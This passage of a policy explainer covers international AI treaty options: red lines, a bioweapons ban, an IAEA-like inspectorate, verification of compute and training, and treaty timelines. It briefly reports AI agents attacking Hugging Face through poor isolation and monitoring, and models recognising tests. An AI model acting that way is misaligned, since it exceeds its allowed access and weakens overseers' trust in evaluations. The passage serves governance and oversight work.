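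Other proposals start with red lines, things that nobody may do with AI or build into it, whatever the benefits. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to have an agreement in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, governments have not begun formal negotiations. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, the campaign's workshops did converge on six subjects: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and lethal autonomous weapons.

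The same study found a mismatch between national laws and the red lines debate, which mostly concerns what models can do. A ban on using AI to attack a hospital is easy to accept because attacking a hospital is already a crime, but a ban on releasing a model that could help with such an attack requires a test, a pass mark and someone trustworthy to run the test.

### Would a ban on AI-made biological weapons be easier?

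The ban that Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council would build on the Biological Weapons Convention, which has 190 member states (SIPRI, *Biological weapons and health security threats*). But talks on how to check compliance with that treaty have made little progress since the United States refused to support a proposal in 2001 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

President Trump reopened the subject in September 2025, when he offered to lead work on "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that software cannot create an inspection regime that the members have not agreed to. Software could help them collect and compare information, for instance by spotting contradictions between a country's declarations and its published research.

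Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that calls for a new agreement are "disconnected from reality". He points out that laboratories and factories have innocent uses, so negotiators once even considered restrictions on breweries. That is a strong objection to inspections. He is less persuasive when he argues that biological weapons are hard to use, even if AI makes them easier to design, and that hardly anyone has used one. Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. A terrorist may also accept a risk of infection that would deter an army.

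A more modest agreement would avoid most of the problem Lewis raises with inspections. Governments would only require developers to test whether their models help with such weapons and to block that help, and would share test methods without the dangerous answers. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* urged the two presidents to begin work on AI and biological weapons when they met in September. They announced nothing on the subject, although neither would have to give up much to start.

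### Could an agency inspect AI as it inspects uranium?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the most common model for an AI inspectorate. Its inspectors keep records of nuclear material, visit sites, monitor them with cameras, take environmental samples and study satellite images. An AI agency would probably keep records of chips and large data centres instead. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposal for the UN to convene such an agency by 2028, after talks between the United States and China.

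*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* answers three common criticisms. The first is that governments disagree about the risks, and the paper replies that independent tests can supply evidence. The second is that software is intangible, and the paper replies that the process of making frontier models is very tangible. If trends continue, one training run in 2030 could use 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The third is that the IAEA has failed, which the paper rejects because most assessments credit the agency with detecting violations and building agreement on safeguards.

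The reply about software applies to training but not to a finished model, which a thief can carry on a few drives. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies a deeper difficulty, which is that an inspector can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment but has no physical property to measure for an AI model's abilities. Counting chips shows how much training a country could do, but not whether the resulting model can write a virus or hide its intentions.

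### What did "Pacing the Frontier" ask for?

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI to do the research that produces better AI, which could make progress much faster. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter had 1,224 signatories, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

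The letter's signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI development if they later decide to, but did not ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes their reason, which is that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

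The signatories left the design open. One possible version would slow development by requiring a company to wait for a fixed period, while outside testers examined a much stronger model, before using that model to help build the next one. The United States can already slow its own companies, but it has no comparable way to delay a Chinese model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

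Some American politicians want to negotiate a treaty. In September, seventeen Democratic senators asked Trump to seek common testing rules with China and to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). But the senators cannot commit the government, and Trump resisted curbs when Xi called for safeguards at the White House that week, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

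Governments would also need to agree on how a pause would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests surveying American and Chinese experts about which risks worry them and what would make it safe to resume development. This is sensible because governments have good reason to refuse a pause they see no way to end.

### What could inspectors check now?

Computing sites are the easiest place to start, because large data centres draw a lot of power and give off heat, which makes them hard to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. If a country had 200 large sites and inspectors visited 20 at random each year, a site with a secret project would have only a one-in-ten chance of being visited that year. It is not yet feasible to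 carry out the most demanding kind of audit, which combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

Inspectors could also track individual chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes site visits as established but invasive and video inspections as relatively established. A newer method times how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 300 kilometres of the server. The paper proposes testing such methods through export controls before a wider agreement needs them.

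Inspectors cannot tell what a chip is doing from its location. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether they could tell from the electric current the chip draws, without reading a company's data. The experiment recorded the current of one Nvidia chip while it trained models, answered users and did other work, including some training hidden inside work declared as answering users. A real inspector would face tens of thousands of chips and an owner who might disguise the pattern of current.

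Training records would give inspectors more detail. A developer could save its data and the model's state at regular points, and inspectors could rerun a small part of the training to see whether the results match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes such partial reruns in a system of six overlapping layers, some on the chips, some elsewhere in the data centre and some that rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat more than one layer.

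Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose devices that monitor every data cable entering or leaving a site in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The devices would store hashes of the traffic, which are short fingerprints that do not reveal its contents. Inspectors could later demand the original data for a few fingerprints and check in a secure facility that the data matches. Neither country would have to trust a processor made by the other. In June the team estimated that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small group of engineers for a few months, so money is not the main obstacle to building one.

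Outside inspectors could also test finished models, much as the American and British institutes already do by agreement. They would need proof that the model they tested was the one the company used. Because leading models are getting better at recognising tests, a good result would be only partly reassuring.

Recent papers identify research as the largest gap. If scientists find a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the chips, inspectors who monitor only large sites will miss it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to police a ban on such research. It would help inspectors that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the frontier. If AI takes over the research, watching those people will become much less useful.

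*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off their hardware if inspectors could not establish that it was not being used for forbidden work. Governments would accept such a drastic rule only if they thought the danger was extreme.

Checks on training would not have prevented the summer's break-ins either. OpenAI had already trained the models whose agents attacked Hugging Face, and the fault lay in how it isolated and monitored them. A treaty meant to prevent such incidents would need rules for running AI systems as well as for building them.

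### Why would inspections get harder during a pause?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to stop advancing frontier AI. Each can pay to monitor the other, advance in secret, or respond to a breach. The agreement can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

Secret training runs become harder to catch as computing power keeps growing while the frontier stands still. Suppose a secret run would take 12 months on the hidden chips a country has today, and the computing power of those chips doubles every year. The same run would take about six months if it began a year from now, and about three if it began in two years. Inspectors who visited every four months could catch the 12-month and six-month runs before they finished but might miss the three-month run.

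In Gan's calibration, safety research that both countries carry out and verify extends the agreement to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These figures depend on his assumptions and are not forecasts, but they suggest that cheaper inspection tools are worth developing before anyone signs, and that a long pause would also have to limit the growth of computing power.

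### What are the objections to a treaty?

The most immediate obstacle to a binding treaty is that the United States refuses to join one. Willing countries have gone ahead without great powers before. Canada called for a ban on landmines in October 1996, and the treaty took effect in March 1999 without the United States, China or Russia. That precedent is weaker for AI because countries that joined the landmine treaty could destroy their own mines, while a country such as Norway has no frontier models to restrict.

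Lewis would start with a small group of powers rather than the UN, because each additional participant makes agreement harder. He thinks any AI agreement without China would have limited value, but warns that Beijing might use negotiations to hold back American companies. He says that in talks on conventional weapons, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Negotiators could guard against this by checking which of both countries' existing models a proposed threshold would cover before agreeing to it.

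AI may also change faster than any treaty. A limit based on the amount of computing used in training could be out of date before parliaments ratified it. Treaties usually handle this problem by putting lasting duties in the main text and numbers in an annex. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, governments can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new agreement. An AI treaty could work similarly, although governments that feared being outvoted would want a way to object.

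Secrecy is a serious problem because inspectors might steal a model or learn how a military uses it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country cover sensitive equipment during a short-notice inspection if it tries to satisfy the inspectors by other means. No country has demanded such an inspection, so the rule has had no real test. Fingerprinting would reveal less than a visit, which is another reason to build the device that Cankaya and colleagues propose.

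A treaty could also lock in the advantage of the countries that lead now. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons, and India refused to sign it partly for that reason. Gan's model gives this worry some support. In the model, a follower learns partly from the leader but has less left to learn as the gap closes, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its initial advantage suggests. The nuclear treaty offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would need a comparable offer, such as guaranteed access to computing power and safe models, because developing countries would otherwise have little reason to accept the limits.

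*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes the overlap between civilian and military AI as the most important barrier. A country can destroy its nerve gas without making its factories less productive, but a limit on military AI could also hold back the software its businesses rely on. This makes broad limits much harder to agree on than a rule about a specific danger.

### How long have earlier treaties taken?

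| Agreement | First proposal or start of drafting | Final text | Entry into force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | December 1953, in a speech by President Eisenhower | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1972, in a draft by the Soviet Union and its allies | September 1992 | April 1997 | 25 years |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | May 1986, in a call by G7 leaders | September 1986 | October 1986 | Under 6 months |
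| Council of Europe AI convention | 2022 | May 2024 | Not yet | Over 4 years so far |

Governments took 12 years after the bombing of Hiroshima to create the IAEA, and even then the agency was fairly weak. The United States had proposed international control of nuclear energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected its plan. The IAEA's inspections were limited at first and became much broader only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. This history conflicts with the view of some scholars, noted in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), that the response to Hiroshima was unified in a way that today's response to AI is not.

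The Chemical Weapons Convention took so long partly because negotiators had to agree on intrusive inspections of private industry as well as the destruction of weapons. The end of the Cold War then made a deal easier.

The 1986 notification convention took effect quickly for several reasons. Radiation from Chernobyl had just crossed many borders, and the Soviet Union and the United States both wanted a warning system. The IAEA could host the talks, and its experts had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before. Governments had to promise only to share information, reports about weapons remained optional, and only three countries had to join for the convention to enter into force.

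A disaster alone does not produce a quick treaty. More than 20 leaders called for a pandemic treaty in March 2021, while COVID-19 was still spreading, but countries did not adopt one until May 2025. They had to settle arguments about vaccines, money and access to virus samples, whereas the 1986 convention left out questions about who should pay.

AI governance may also have less time than earlier arms control had. *The Tragedy of Productivity* points out that the nuclear and chemical treaties came after people had used the weapons, so governments could learn from what had happened. It conjectures that the time between credible evidence of a dangerous AI ability and its deployment will be shorter than the decades those treaties took. Nobody can measure that period in advance, but the possibility that it will be short is a good reason to prepare draft texts and test inspection methods now.

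### What could governments negotiate by late 2027?

| Proposal | Within reach by late 2027? | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing the Council of Europe convention into force | Yes, with four more ratifications | Delays in national parliaments |
| A treaty that only requires warnings about AI incidents | A text among willing countries, but probably without the United States | A serious incident in several countries at once, including the United States |
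| Red lines | A declaration about uses that are already crimes, but no binding limits on models' abilities | Tests that the main developers' governments all accept |
| Biological weapons | A US-China exchange of safeguards and test methods, but no ban with inspections | Orders from both presidents to negotiate one |
| Trials of inspection tools | Yes, at data centres whose owners volunteer | A ban on participation by the US or Chinese government |
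| An agency that inspects frontier developers | No | American and Chinese consent to foreign inspectors |
| A binding limit on the pace of development | No | A shared belief in Washington and Beijing that automated research threatens their own control |

A treaty that only requires countries to warn each other about AI incidents is the best option for a new binding agreement, because it most resembles the nuclear accident convention that states agreed quickly in 1986. Willing countries could draft it before a disaster and require only a few ratifications for it to take effect, so that others could join quickly after one. They would still have to choose an organisation to run it, since AI has no equivalent of the IAEA that could start work immediately.

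American policy could change without a disaster. The administration objects to international supervision, but it has already agreed to exchange warnings with China and has offered to help verify the ban on biological weapons. By paying for a joint trial of inspection tools, it would grant much of what the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories requested, and American companies would not come under a new authority. The next change to watch for would be the United States letting a foreign inspector into an American data centre, with China offering the same.
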